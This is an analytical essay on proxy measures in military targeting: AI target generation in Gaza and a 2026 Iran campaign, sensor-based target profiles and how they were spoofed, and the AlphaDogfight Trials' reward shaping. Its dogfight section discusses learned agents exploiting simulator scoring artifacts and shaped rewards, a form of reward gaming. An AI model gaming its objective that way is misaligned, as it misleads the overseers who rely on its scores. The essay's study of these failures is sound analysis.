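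Intelligence staff can lengthen a target list honestly by finding new evidence, but that is slow. They can also add targets without learning anything new about the enemy, by lowering the threshold for inclusion or counting police officers as operatives. Another way is to look for high-rises in which half a floor could be attributed to Hamas, which a source who took part in earlier offensives described being asked to do.

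Lowering a threshold can reflect a sincere judgment about the war. After October 7, a commander might have decided that missing a militant had become more dangerous, and accepted more mistakes in return. That decision may be wrong or unlawful, since the law presumes people to be civilians, but it is not proxy gaming, because its purpose is not to lengthen the target list. In B.'s account, however, people just below the old threshold became targets because that day's list was short, although they had not become more dangerous overnight. If B. is right, this is proxy gaming, but the claim rests on one officer's word and the military has published no record of its thresholds.

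### More targets than the air force can bomb

Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief of staff, said the military once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new AI-based system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. The number of targets struck also rose, according to figures collected by +972 Magazine.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
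| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | about 190 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to November 10 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the Israeli air force ran out of targets with military value. The shortage forced commanders to ask what more bombing would achieve. In 2023 a senior officer told the *Jerusalem Post* that the military could now generate targets faster than it attacked them, so a shortage would no longer force commanders to ask that question.

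Software explains only part of the increase, because the military had also widened its definition of a target. Power targets made up 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets it bombed in 2023. One security source said that toppling high-rises, a type of power target, had failed to put pressure on Hamas in 2021. A strike on a high-rise adds as much to the total as a strike on a rocket launcher.

The Israeli military told the *Washington Post* that its tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage", according to The Jerusalem Post. Even if that is true of each strike, total civilian deaths could rise if the military carried out more strikes. If better information cut civilian deaths per strike by a fifth while the number of strikes tripled, the total would be 2.4 times as high.

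### The 2026 war on Iran

American commanders publicized similar totals after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, an AI program that combines intelligence data, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, called its scale nearly double that of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Israel National News reported that in the fourth week he announced the 10,000th target and said the campaign was "on plan or ahead of plan".

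*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after a month. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

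On the first day, missiles also hit an elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reports that a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible. Officers had prepared the coordinates from outdated data, and the building had once belonged to the neighboring Iranian base.

No one has proven that AI caused the Minab school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes too far. According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg found that overreliance on AI was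 one of several causes, along with old intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry as of late November.

These reports are compatible, because software may recommend a school as a target if the database still lists it as a military site. According to The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note was in a system not connected to the targeting database. Planners working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake.

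There is better evidence that AI raised the pace. Cooper said it let planners do hours or days of work in seconds, though he had reason to praise the tools, and nobody has published a comparison with the same staff working without them. Pace matters even if the software adds no errors of its own. If one target in 500 is wrong, a force that hits 1,000 targets a day will hit two wrong places a day, while one that hits 100 a day will hit one every five days. Faster work can also leave less time to find errors. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate it.

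CNN's sources partly support this. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". But the warnings were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform, so in this case people overrode software warnings that were a reason to slow down. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Such a check would have prevented the strike on the school only if it had searched the system that held the analyst's note and officials had acted on the warning.

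## Sensor signatures as stand-ins for lawful targets

Lavender rated people on data about their lives, and an officer then approved the attack. An autonomous weapon has no officer in that role and usually has much less data. The law of war protects people and objects according to their status, behavior and use, which no sensor measures directly. Sensors can detect heat, sound, weight, movement, shape or radio signals, so a weapon's designers have to choose a pattern of these that lawful targets usually produce.

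In *Target profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organization that scrutinizes new weapons, calls this pattern a target profile. It is the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. Land mines are the simplest example. A typical antipersonnel mine explodes under any weight above 10 kilograms. It is meant for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat also matches the profile. An antivehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, but a farmer's tractor still matches it.

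Moyes argues that a commander has to know everything that matches a profile, including things she does not want to hit. Suppose a weapon seeks hot engines, but engineers test it only against armored vehicles. They could honestly tell her that it finds armored vehicles, and she might not learn that it also finds cars. A broad profile leads to strikes on things like cars, while a narrow one misses real targets. An enemy can exploit either weakness by hiding the signature or faking it. How well a signature works in war therefore depends partly on what the enemy has to give up to hide it.

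### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In the late 1960s the United States tried to stop North Vietnamese trucks from carrying supplies south through Laos on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads. Under the Igloo White program, American forces planted about 20,000 sensors along the roads, most of which detected sound or ground vibrations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), aircraft relayed the signals to a center in Thailand, where analysts used computers to predict where a convoy was heading and when it would arrive. People ordered the attacks, so this was not an autonomous weapon, but crews often bombed trucks that nobody had seen. An Air Force general explained in 1971 that the sensors could not locate each truck precisely, so aircraft bombed the whole zone.

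The sensors used noise or vibration as a proxy for supply trucks. Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, also set off the seismic sensors. A later type picked up electrical signals from the ignition of gasoline engines. Bernard Nalty's official history, *The War against Trucks*, describes a 1971 trial of 44 of these ignition sensors, whose readings matched those of other sensors nearby about 80 percent of the time. They could not detect diesel engines, and lightning sometimes set them off.

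The North Vietnamese destroyed some sensors and tried to fool others. They drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, since one kind of sensor detected people by their sweat and urine. The website The Ho Chi Minh Trail also repeats stories of trucks driving in circles around a sensor to imitate a convoy, but calls them unverified.

Avoiding the sensors probably worked better than fooling them. A wartime history from the US Air Force's Project CHECO quotes a February 1971 message reporting that sensors on the main monitored road into Cambodia had detected 11 vehicles heading for the border. The American command thought the enemy was floating supplies down a nearby river and moving them across the border by oxcart and bicycle. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after traveling the whole trail undetected. These detours took a lot of labor, but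 the supplies still arrived.

### How many trucks did the bombing destroy?

The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. The last figure was higher than the estimated size of North Vietnam's truck fleet, yet reconnaissance aircraft were still photographing thousands of trucks.

Crews flying at night could not inspect a truck after attacking it, so they needed a second proxy for its destruction. In 1970–71 the crews of AC-130 gunships reported a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimeter shell hit it, and as damaged if a shell landed just short. No higher headquarters had ordered these rules, and Project CHECO could not explain how they began. Late in the season the Air Force tested the rules by having gunships fire at American trucks. Near misses did little except flatten tires, and some direct hits caused only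 minor, easily repaired damage. From then on, crews could report a truck as destroyed only if it exploded or burned. The Air Force estimated that this rule would have cut the gunships' season total of destroyed trucks from 10,112 to about 4,595.

Even the new rule was too generous, because mechanics could sometimes salvage a truck that had burned. One wing commander had said his unit's kills were five times higher with a favorite incendiary bomb, but the fires made the bomb look far more effective than it was. In a 1969 test in Florida, a bomber dropped it on parked trucks loaded with fuel. *The War against Trucks* reports that the bomb damaged only one of the 46 trucks in the impact area beyond repair.

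Photographs were a more direct check. In 1969–70 a reconnaissance wing received requests to verify 4,747 claimed kills, and it confirmed 171, or less than 4 percent. The true share was certainly higher, since crews sometimes reported the wrong coordinates and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks under the trees. Even allowing for both problems, the wing's commander thought he should have been able to confirm far more.

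Sensor data also cast doubt on the claims. In 1970–71 the sensors indicated that about 4,500 more trucks had entered Laos from North Vietnam than had gone back. Analysts allowed for another 1,500 and concluded that the enemy had needed to replace about 6,000 trucks, but crews had reported 20,926 destroyed or damaged. The Air Force had answered a similar comparison the year before by pointing out that many trucks used roads without sensors. That objection was fair, but it also undermined the Air Force's estimates of how few supplies were getting through, which analysts made by subtracting the trucks that crews reported destroyed from those that sensors detected near the border. Each false kill therefore raised the count of trucks destroyed and lowered the estimate of supplies getting through.

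The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent. For 1970–71 this gives about 5,200 trucks, close to the 6,000 that analysts had derived from the sensors, although the discount was arbitrary and the match may be luck. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark has defended the claims. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. Project CHECO found no such match, at least for 1970–71. North Vietnam asked its allies for 5,000 to 6,000 trucks for the following year, a record but far fewer than the reported losses. The bombing clearly destroyed many trucks, but the count was probably much too high. These accounts don't show that crews loosened the rules to improve their scores, so much of the error may have been honest.

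### Sea mines

A sea mine can respond to a ship's noise, its magnetic field or the change in water pressure as it passes. The intended target is usually an enemy warship, but merchant ships also have engines and steel hulls. Background noise can confuse an acoustic mine in shallow water, and a magnetic storm can set off a magnetic mine when no ship is near. Designers can narrow the target profile by requiring several kinds of signal at once. They can also program a weapon with the sounds of particular enemy ships, which Article 36 thinks few other objects might match.

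Navies have long known how to fake these signatures. *Mineman*, a US Navy training manual, explains in its chapter *Magnetic Minesweeping* that a minesweeper creates a magnetic field a safe distance behind itself, so that mines react as if a ship were passing overhead. A US patent, *Device and method for neutralization of underwater mines*, describes a small expendable device that transmits a ship's acoustic and magnetic signatures. Pressure signatures are harder to fake. Another chapter of the undated manual, *Combination Minesweeping*, states that no sweeping device at the time could simulate a ship's pressure signature.

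Ships can also hide from mines. Popular Science's *A Terrible Thing That Waits (Under the Ocean)* describes degaussing, in which electric coils in a ship cancel most of its effect on the surrounding magnetic field. A degaussed warship can still fight, so its navy gives up very little by using the coils. A merchant ship without them may then match the mine's profile better than the warship does.

### Radar-seeking drones

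The Harpy's target profile is the signal of an enemy radar, usually one that guides antiaircraft missiles. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the Harpy as an early autonomous weapon whose simple tracking makes it predictable. Any radar that transmits a similar signal can match the profile, including a friendly radar of the same model. An enemy can also set up a cheap transmitter as a decoy.

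The obvious way to hide a radar is to switch it off, but then its crew can't use it to find aircraft, so the attacker gets much of what it wanted without destroying anything. This makes a radar signal a much better proxy than the rumble of a truck, since the enemy has to stop the threatening activity to hide it. A commander who judged the drones only by how many radars they destroyed would miss this success.

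A radar's signal contains no information about its surroundings. A radar on the roof of an apartment building can transmit the same signal as one in an empty field, so a system cannot determine from a signal match alone whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

### Image recognition

Many newer drones carry cameras and software trained on pictures of targets. The Russian Lancet, which crashes into its target and has been widely used in Ukraine, reportedly has some of this capability. The proxy for tanks, launchers and other military equipment is a pattern of pixels like those in the training pictures. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed T-72 tanks, so shape alone does not show whose tank it is. The problem is worse with trucks, which civilians also use. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack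 similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

An enemy can cheaply hide a vehicle from a camera with nets and branches, or fake one with plywood or an inflatable model. A truck under a net can still carry ammunition at night. Trained software adds another problem, because it has no list of target signals that an engineer can read, as a rule-based weapon that looks for radar signals does. Article 36 points out that the objects a trained model wrongly accepts may look nothing like the target to a human, so testers may not know which objects to try.

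Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry most about conditions that differ from those in training. Software that learned to recognize vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Even if engineers train it on many landscapes, they may tune and test it only in temperate Europe, which can make it less accurate elsewhere without anyone noticing. These plausible scenarios are based on known weaknesses of such software, not on battlefield incidents.

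Field evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. Reports of the V2U, a Russian drone that appeared in Ukraine in 2025, do not establish how often it selects the wrong targets. The videos that Ukrainian units submit for points can't show how often software makes this mistake either, because pilots chose most of those targets. The evidence is also likely to be poorest where the software matters most, because a drone whose link has been cut by jamming cannot send back pictures of what it is about to hit.

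### Signature strikes

People also attack on the basis of signatures. In Pakistan and Yemen, American drone crews carried out "signature strikes" on unidentified people whose behavior resembled that of militants. Analysts watched where men traveled, whom they met and whether they carried weapons, and used this "pattern of life" as a proxy for membership of an armed group. In places where many men own rifles, guests traveling to a wedding can match such a pattern. A militant who knows the pattern can avoid matching it by traveling alone or with his family. The legal scholar Maya Brehm, whom Article 36 quotes, argues that sorting people by correlations always produces some errors, and she doubts that an algorithm can adequately capture the relevant circumstances.

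American officials also reportedly counted military-age men killed in a strike as combatants unless later intelligence cleared them. The US government denied in 2016 that it treated all such men this way. If the reports were right, age and sex were a second proxy, which officials used to check the first. Suppose a strike kills three militants and five farmers, all men of military age. The record would list eight combatants and no civilians, and anyone using it to check the pattern of behavior would conclude that the pattern had identified only combatants. Moyes fears that if a government accepts age and sex as enough to classify the dead, it may come to accept them as a weapon's target profile.

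### When lawful targets are rare

In the invented Lavender example, a lower threshold filled the list with wrong names. Even at a fixed threshold, an accurate recognizer can select mostly wrong targets if people use it where lawful targets are rare. Suppose a drone attacks the first truck its software accepts, and the software accepts 95 percent of the military trucks it sees and only 1 percent of the civilian ones. These numbers and those below are invented.

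| Place | Military trucks | Civilian trucks | Military trucks accepted | Civilian trucks accepted | Civilian share of accepted trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 100 | 100 | 95 | 1 | 1% |
| Evacuated front line | 40 | 200 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Road behind the front | 20 | 2,000 | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| Town | 2 | 5,000 | 1.9 | 50 | 96% |

The software is equally good in all four places. If accuracy means the share of all trucks classified correctly, it is 97 percent on the test range and 99 percent in the town, because nearly every truck in the town is civilian and the software correctly rejects most of them. A drone sent to the town would still almost certainly attack a civilian.

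If there are *M* military trucks and *N* civilian ones, and the software accepts a fraction *h* of the first and *f* of the second, then

military trucks accepted / civilian trucks accepted = (*M* / *N*) × (*h* / *f*).

Here *h*/*f* is 95, so most accepted trucks are civilian wherever civilian trucks outnumber military ones by more than 95 to one. Engineers can measure *h* and *f* on a test range, at least for conditions like those on the range. The ratio *M*/*N* depends on where and when a commander uses the drone, so testing the software cannot determine it.

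The ratio also changes during a campaign. If drones destroy 19 of the 20 military trucks on the road behind the front while civilian traffic continues, the next wave will find about one military truck for every 20 civilian ones that the software accepts. A larger share of its strikes will then hit civilian trucks, even though the weapon has not changed. Decoys also reduce the share of real targets. If the enemy had parked 60 plywood trucks on that road before the first wave and the software accepted 80 percent of them, only 19 of the 87 accepted objects would be military trucks.

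The example assumes that the drone sees each truck once. A drone that can circle and look again may correct some of its first mistakes, but looking repeatedly at thousands of civilian trucks also creates more chances to misidentify one as a target.

### Surrender, wounds and ambulances

People are harder to classify than trucks because their protection can depend on what they intend. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he means to profit from them himself, but not if he is helping the enemy. A camera could record the same movements in both cases.

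States don't agree on a single sign of surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to talk. A soldier who sees one can stop shooting and find out which is meant. The ICRC says that a man laying down his rifle and raising his hands may produce much the same sensor data as a man about to shoulder his rifle and fire.

Wounded soldiers are also hard to identify by how they move. An unconscious soldier and a sniper both lie still, and a wounded soldier who staggers toward enemy lines for medical help may appear to be attacking. If an army used large numbers of weapons that could not recognize the wounded, the weapons might strike people whom earlier strikes had already disabled. The ICRC thinks this could violate the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

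Because medical vehicles carry a red cross or red crescent, engineers could program a weapon to attack hot engines unless it detects one of these emblems nearby. But mud can cover an emblem, and a heat sensor may not detect paint at all. Article 36 also objects that this design would erode the legal presumption of civilian status by making civilians responsible for identifying themselves. An enemy that learned a red cross stopped drones would have a reason to paint one on its ammunition trucks, and attackers might then stop trusting the emblem on real ambulances. These are good reasons not to rely on the rule, but adding it to an already narrow target profile might still save some lives.

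### When is a signature good enough?

The best argument for signatures is that some of them correspond closely to military use. An air-defense radar is in military use whenever it transmits, and few civilian objects move like an incoming missile. The ICRC accepts part of this argument and considers the risk of unlawful attacks lower for weapons used only against objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks.

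People misidentify targets too. In December 1967, the crew of an American bomber with a low-light television camera mistakenly attacked a police post in South Vietnam, according to *The War against Trucks*. The 2026 strike on the school in Minab resulted from outdated data that people had failed to check. A fair comparison would therefore set a weapon's error rate against that of people in the same conditions. A machine might well recognize a radar signal better than a person would, although Patriot missile batteries have shot down allied aircraft after misclassifying them. But people can wait or ask when they are unsure, and different crews tend to make different mistakes. If a thousand drones share one faulty profile, they may all make the same mistake before anyone discovers it.

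The ICRC recommends a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, with further limits on time, area and circumstances. Article 36 also suggests banning weapons that target people, as well as those that can change their own profiles once in use. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) go further and want states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until new rules exist.

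The ICRC's restriction would probably encourage the enemy to use ordinary trucks, because autonomous weapons could not attack them. But soldiers could still attack those trucks with other weapons once they had identified them. Signatures also work worst for ordinary trucks, because so many of the other trucks on the road belong to civilians.

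## Simulated dogfights and the scoring rules of the AlphaDogfight Trials

Engineers who build a weapon around a sensor signature decide in advance what it will attack and how, whereas a learned agent can develop tactics that nobody gave it. The AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between computer pilots held entirely in a simulator in 2019 and 2020, are an unusually well-documented military example because Lockheed Martin, whose agent came second, published its reward functions.

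The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. It also hoped that a good performance would lead pilots to trust such software. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the viewpoint of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator and ran the events. Eight teams entered, including small companies, a university research institute and Lockheed Martin, a large defense contractor. Their programs flew simulated F-16 fighters one against one and could use only the gun, which, according to Verdict, made the contest more like the Second World War than modern air combat.

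After three preliminary rounds, the finals took place on August 18–20, 2020. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed in the last match by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then fought a human F-16 pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Heron's agent won 5–0, and Banger never hit it. *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020) reports that the agent won all five rounds in under two minutes.

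Some accounts, including Scharre's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), give the score as 15–0. That figure probably counts gun attacks rather than fights. A Navy squadron commander, writing in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by Banger.

### How the simulator kept score

The simulator had no bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's agent, explain that each aircraft had a stock of "health". It lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of the opponent's nose. The cone was 2 degrees wide and ran from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the aircraft, so at 1,000 feet it was only about 35 feet across. At a distance of *d* feet within that range,

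damage per second = (3000 − *d*) / 2500.

The damage rate was 0.2 at 2,500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet, but zero when the aircraft were closer than 500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it was less than 1,000 feet above the ground. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

This score is a proxy for winning a real gunfight, and it leaves out a good deal. The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, without sensor noise. Agents did not have to aim ahead of a crossing target, as a pilot must because bullets take time to arrive. The published list of the agents' inputs includes fuel but not ammunition, although a real F-16 carries only enough for about five seconds of firing. The published rules also include no penalty for colliding or nearly colliding with the opponent.

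An agent could win without hitting its opponent, for example by luring it toward the ground, because an aircraft that flew too low also lost. This gap in the rules turned out to matter little. When Lockheed tested the version of its agent that it later entered in the finals, only 8 of that version's 191 wins came about this way.

The damage formula had a larger effect because it strongly favored staying on target as the range closed. If an agent flies straight at its opponent and the distance between them shrinks by 1,250 feet per second, the opponent spends two seconds in the cone and takes 1 unit of damage in total. The stretch from 800 to 500 feet is only 12 percent of the distance closed in that time but accounts for about 23 percent of the damage. An agent that turns away at 800 feet gives up the chance to inflict that damage, while an opponent that keeps its aim may still inflict as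 much.

### What Lockheed rewarded

An untrained agent would almost never point its nose within a degree of another fighter at the right distance, so it would have little to learn from. Lockheed therefore used reward shaping. Its agent, PHANG-MAN, combined three policies, each trained separately with its own reward function, with a selector that chose among them ten times a second.

The reward functions depend on two angles. The track angle measures how far the agent's nose points away from its opponent, and is zero when the agent points straight at it. The adverse angle measures the agent's position around the opponent, from zero directly behind its tail to 180 degrees directly in front of its nose. Dividing both by 180 gives *θ* for the track angle and *φ* for the adverse angle, each between 0 and 1.

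The first policy tried to reach what pilots call the control zone, an area behind the opponent from which it cannot easily shake off its pursuer. The main term in its reward was

*r* = (*θ* − 2) *S*(*φ*) − *θ* + 1,

where *S*(*φ*) is a smooth switch that is close to 0 behind the opponent and close to 1 in front of it. The other two policies, an aggressive and a conservative "shooter", had a simpler term in its place:

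*r* = −*θ*<sup>4/9</sup>.

This term contains no *φ*, so it does not depend on which side the agent attacks from. Evaluating the two formulas at typical positions shows how much leaving out *φ* changes the result.

| Agent's position | Control-zone policy | Shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | +1 | 0 |
| Beside the opponent, pointing at it | 0 | 0 |
| Nose to nose with the opponent | −1 | 0 |
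| In front of the opponent, pointing away | −1 | −1 |

A nose-to-nose position is as bad for the control-zone policy as having the opponent on its tail, but for the shooters it is as good as being behind the opponent, because their term can give at most zero. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on, and attribute this to the missing angle.

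The table makes that explanation plausible, but Lockheed did not test it by removing only the angle. The shooters also trained mostly from positions in which one aircraft already had the other in its cone, and they had no penalty for following an opponent too closely. They were still penalized in most head-on attacks, because all three policies lost points when the opponent aimed at them.

Lockheed left out the adverse angle because it wanted aggressive shooters, but an engineer could easily make the same kind of omission by accident. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping tends to encourage behavior that the developers did not intend or that is "not in the spirit of the game." It can also keep an agent from finding the best policy, they add, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. Without the adverse angle, nothing in the position term discourages head-on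 attacks, but including it may keep the agent from discovering that such attacks win.

Leaving out the shaping can also hurt performance. Lockheed tried a selector that was rewarded only for aiming at the opponent and penalized only for letting the opponent aim at it. In 300 test fights, it won 91 more than it lost. Lockheed's finals version, whose selector also had terms for pointing at the opponent and staying above the minimum altitude, won 134 more than it lost. The two versions were trained slightly differently, so the extra terms may not explain the whole difference.

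### Why Lockheed's agent lost the final

Lockheed's agent landed 7 percent more shots than Heron's but lost most of their fights. It shot from farther away on average, so each shot did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it tended to stop attacking and maneuver for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Most fights ended in the first exchange, with Heron's aircraft barely surviving. When Lockheed's agent survived that exchange, it usually gained the better position.

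Pope and colleagues suspect that a training shortcut caused this. Fights between the shooters had often ended almost as soon as one of them took aim, which left little experience to learn from, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. One exchange rarely decided these longer fights, so it made sense to prepare for the next one, but in the contest there was often no next exchange. The team had also left the opponent's remaining health out of the agent's inputs, so the agent could not detect when one more hit would win.

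Lockheed's published formulas suggest another cause. The table compares the contest's damage rate with the reward that the selector received for a well-aimed shot.

| Distance in feet | Damage per second in the contest | Selector's reward for a well-aimed shot |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 5.0 |

The selector received the same reward for a shot at 2,500 feet as for one at 1,500, although the closer shot did three times the damage. It received almost nothing for a shot at 800 feet, which did even more damage. An agent that maximizes this reward should collect many distant hits and make little effort to score hits at close range, which is roughly what Lockheed's agent did. Pope and colleagues don't mention this explanation. Retraining the agent with a corrected formula would show how much it mattered.

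Either way, the final exposed two proxies. The shaped reward stood in for the contest's score, which stood in for success in a real fight. Lockheed's agent lost partly because its shaped reward didn't match the contest's score. DeMay and colleagues suggest that curriculum learning, in which an agent starts with an easier task and gradually moves to the real one, can avoid the need for shaped rewards. But if Pope and colleagues are right about the extra health, changing the training task can distort an agent's behavior just as changing the reward can.

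### A difference of one in a million

Lockheed also found that the same agent, from the same starting position, could win on one computer and lose on another. Identical networks with identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million, depending on the type of graphics processor. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second, up to 15,000 times in a full fight, and the differences accumulated until the aircraft was in a different place. Pope and colleagues think the processors rounded numbers differently, though they had not confirmed it. To deal with the problem, they trained the agent on numbers cut to six decimal places and cut its commands to two decimal places.

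When two aircraft are evenly matched, almost any small disturbance can decide a fight, though the share of fights that an agent wins may hardly change. One successful fight is therefore weak evidence about the next. A team that tests a learned pilot on one processor and installs it on another should repeat the tests.

### Head-on gun attacks

Heron's agent usually turned straight toward its opponent, fired as the two aircraft approached each other, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. In Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, Heron engineer Ben Bell says that Heron won many of its fights with Lockheed because the nose of Lockheed's aircraft was off by one degree.

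American pilots are not allowed to practice head-on gun attacks. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), a set of training rules, normally requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart. Pilots must also break off a gun attack within 9,000 feet if they are more than 135 degrees from the target's tail, and so approaching its nose. Any head-on shot that scored in the contest would have broken that rule. The U.S. Navy's *NATOPS Briefing Guide* for one training squadron bans head-on gun attacks altogether.

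The main reason is that two pilots who point their aircraft at each other may collide. In combat, a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may also fly into the debris and lose his own engine, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Head-on shots are also hard for people. The Navy commander estimated that a pilot would have about three seconds to track the other aircraft, judge the shot, fire and get out of the way. He thought the chance of a hit was low. He added that most pilots aren't in the habit of using the attack in combat because they can't train for it.

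How much risk an agent accepts depends on how its designers weigh its own survival. Bell said that Heron's agent gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and limiting its own risk, and that it would attack if it saw a 51 percent chance of a kill. The arithmetic is simple if every attack ends with exactly one aircraft destroyed. Let *p* be the agent's chance of winning, and let its own loss count *w* times as much as a kill. Attacking is worthwhile when *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) is positive, or

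*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*).

With equal weights, *w* is 1 and the agent attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 50 percent. If its own loss counts nine times as much, it needs a 90 percent chance. An air force that sent 100 aircraft into attacks with a 51 percent chance of winning would expect to lose 49. In the contest, losing an aircraft meant losing one round. Bell said Heron could adjust the agent to give its own safety more priority.

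### The human pilot's handicaps

GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech institute that entered another team, pointed out that pilots don't normally train with a virtual-reality headset like the one Banger used. An F-35 instructor told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of dogfighting is perceiving what the opponent is doing. The simulator did this for Heron's agent, but it helped Banger much less, with an icon that pointed toward his opponent when it was out of view and a red flash when he was under fire.

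Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilot began by following the usual rules from his training, which did not bind the agent. After four defeats, he said that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working. In the fifth fight, he turned hard away from the agent and dived. He lasted longer but still lost.

Some of the conditions favored the human pilot. He had watched the agent's earlier fights, so he expected its head-on attacks. He also didn't feel the simulated turns at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. The Navy commander once went home for a nap after holding 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge.

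Five fights are too few to show how much each of these conditions mattered. But the human's handicaps can't explain why Heron's agent had 213 kills and 16 losses against the other programs, which had the same perfect information and no training rules to unlearn. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, partly with aggressive shots from the front and side.

### A loophole or a good tactic?

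Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the program for DARPA, said in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that modeling and simulation is "doomed to succeed." He cautioned that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that the organizers had not considered.

The scoring rules contain several possible artifacts of this kind. The simulation did not model bullets, which made shots at a crossing aircraft too easy, because an agent could score by pointing straight at a target that real bullets would have missed. This simplification helps much less in a head-on pass, where the target hardly moves across the sights, so it is probably not the most important artifact.

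The damage rules are more suspicious. A fight ended as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, and the other aircraft won however little health it had left. Heron had very little left in many of its wins over Lockheed. In a real fight, bullets that the losing pilot had already fired might well bring down the winner too, so some of Heron's 16 kills in the final could have been mutual destruction. The lack of any stated penalty for collisions or debris also suggests that the scoring overlooked risks to the winner.

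Scharre, a defense analyst, favors the other interpretation. He points out that the agent learned the head-on attack by itself and could make split-second shots that a fighter pilot called almost impossible for humans. Militaries would probably welcome superhuman precision, even though gamers may regard it as unfair. The Navy commander was also impressed and thought an AI with the same cockpit data could take a valid missile shot faster than he could.

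Human tactics are also partly a product of artificial rules. The ban on head-on gun attacks exists to keep pilots alive in training, so it isn't evidence that the attack is bad in war. The commander describes another distortion, which arises because practice fights often continue after the first shots so that pilots can learn more. Some pilots come back congratulating themselves on their gun footage, then discover in the debriefing that the other aircraft had shot them well before that.

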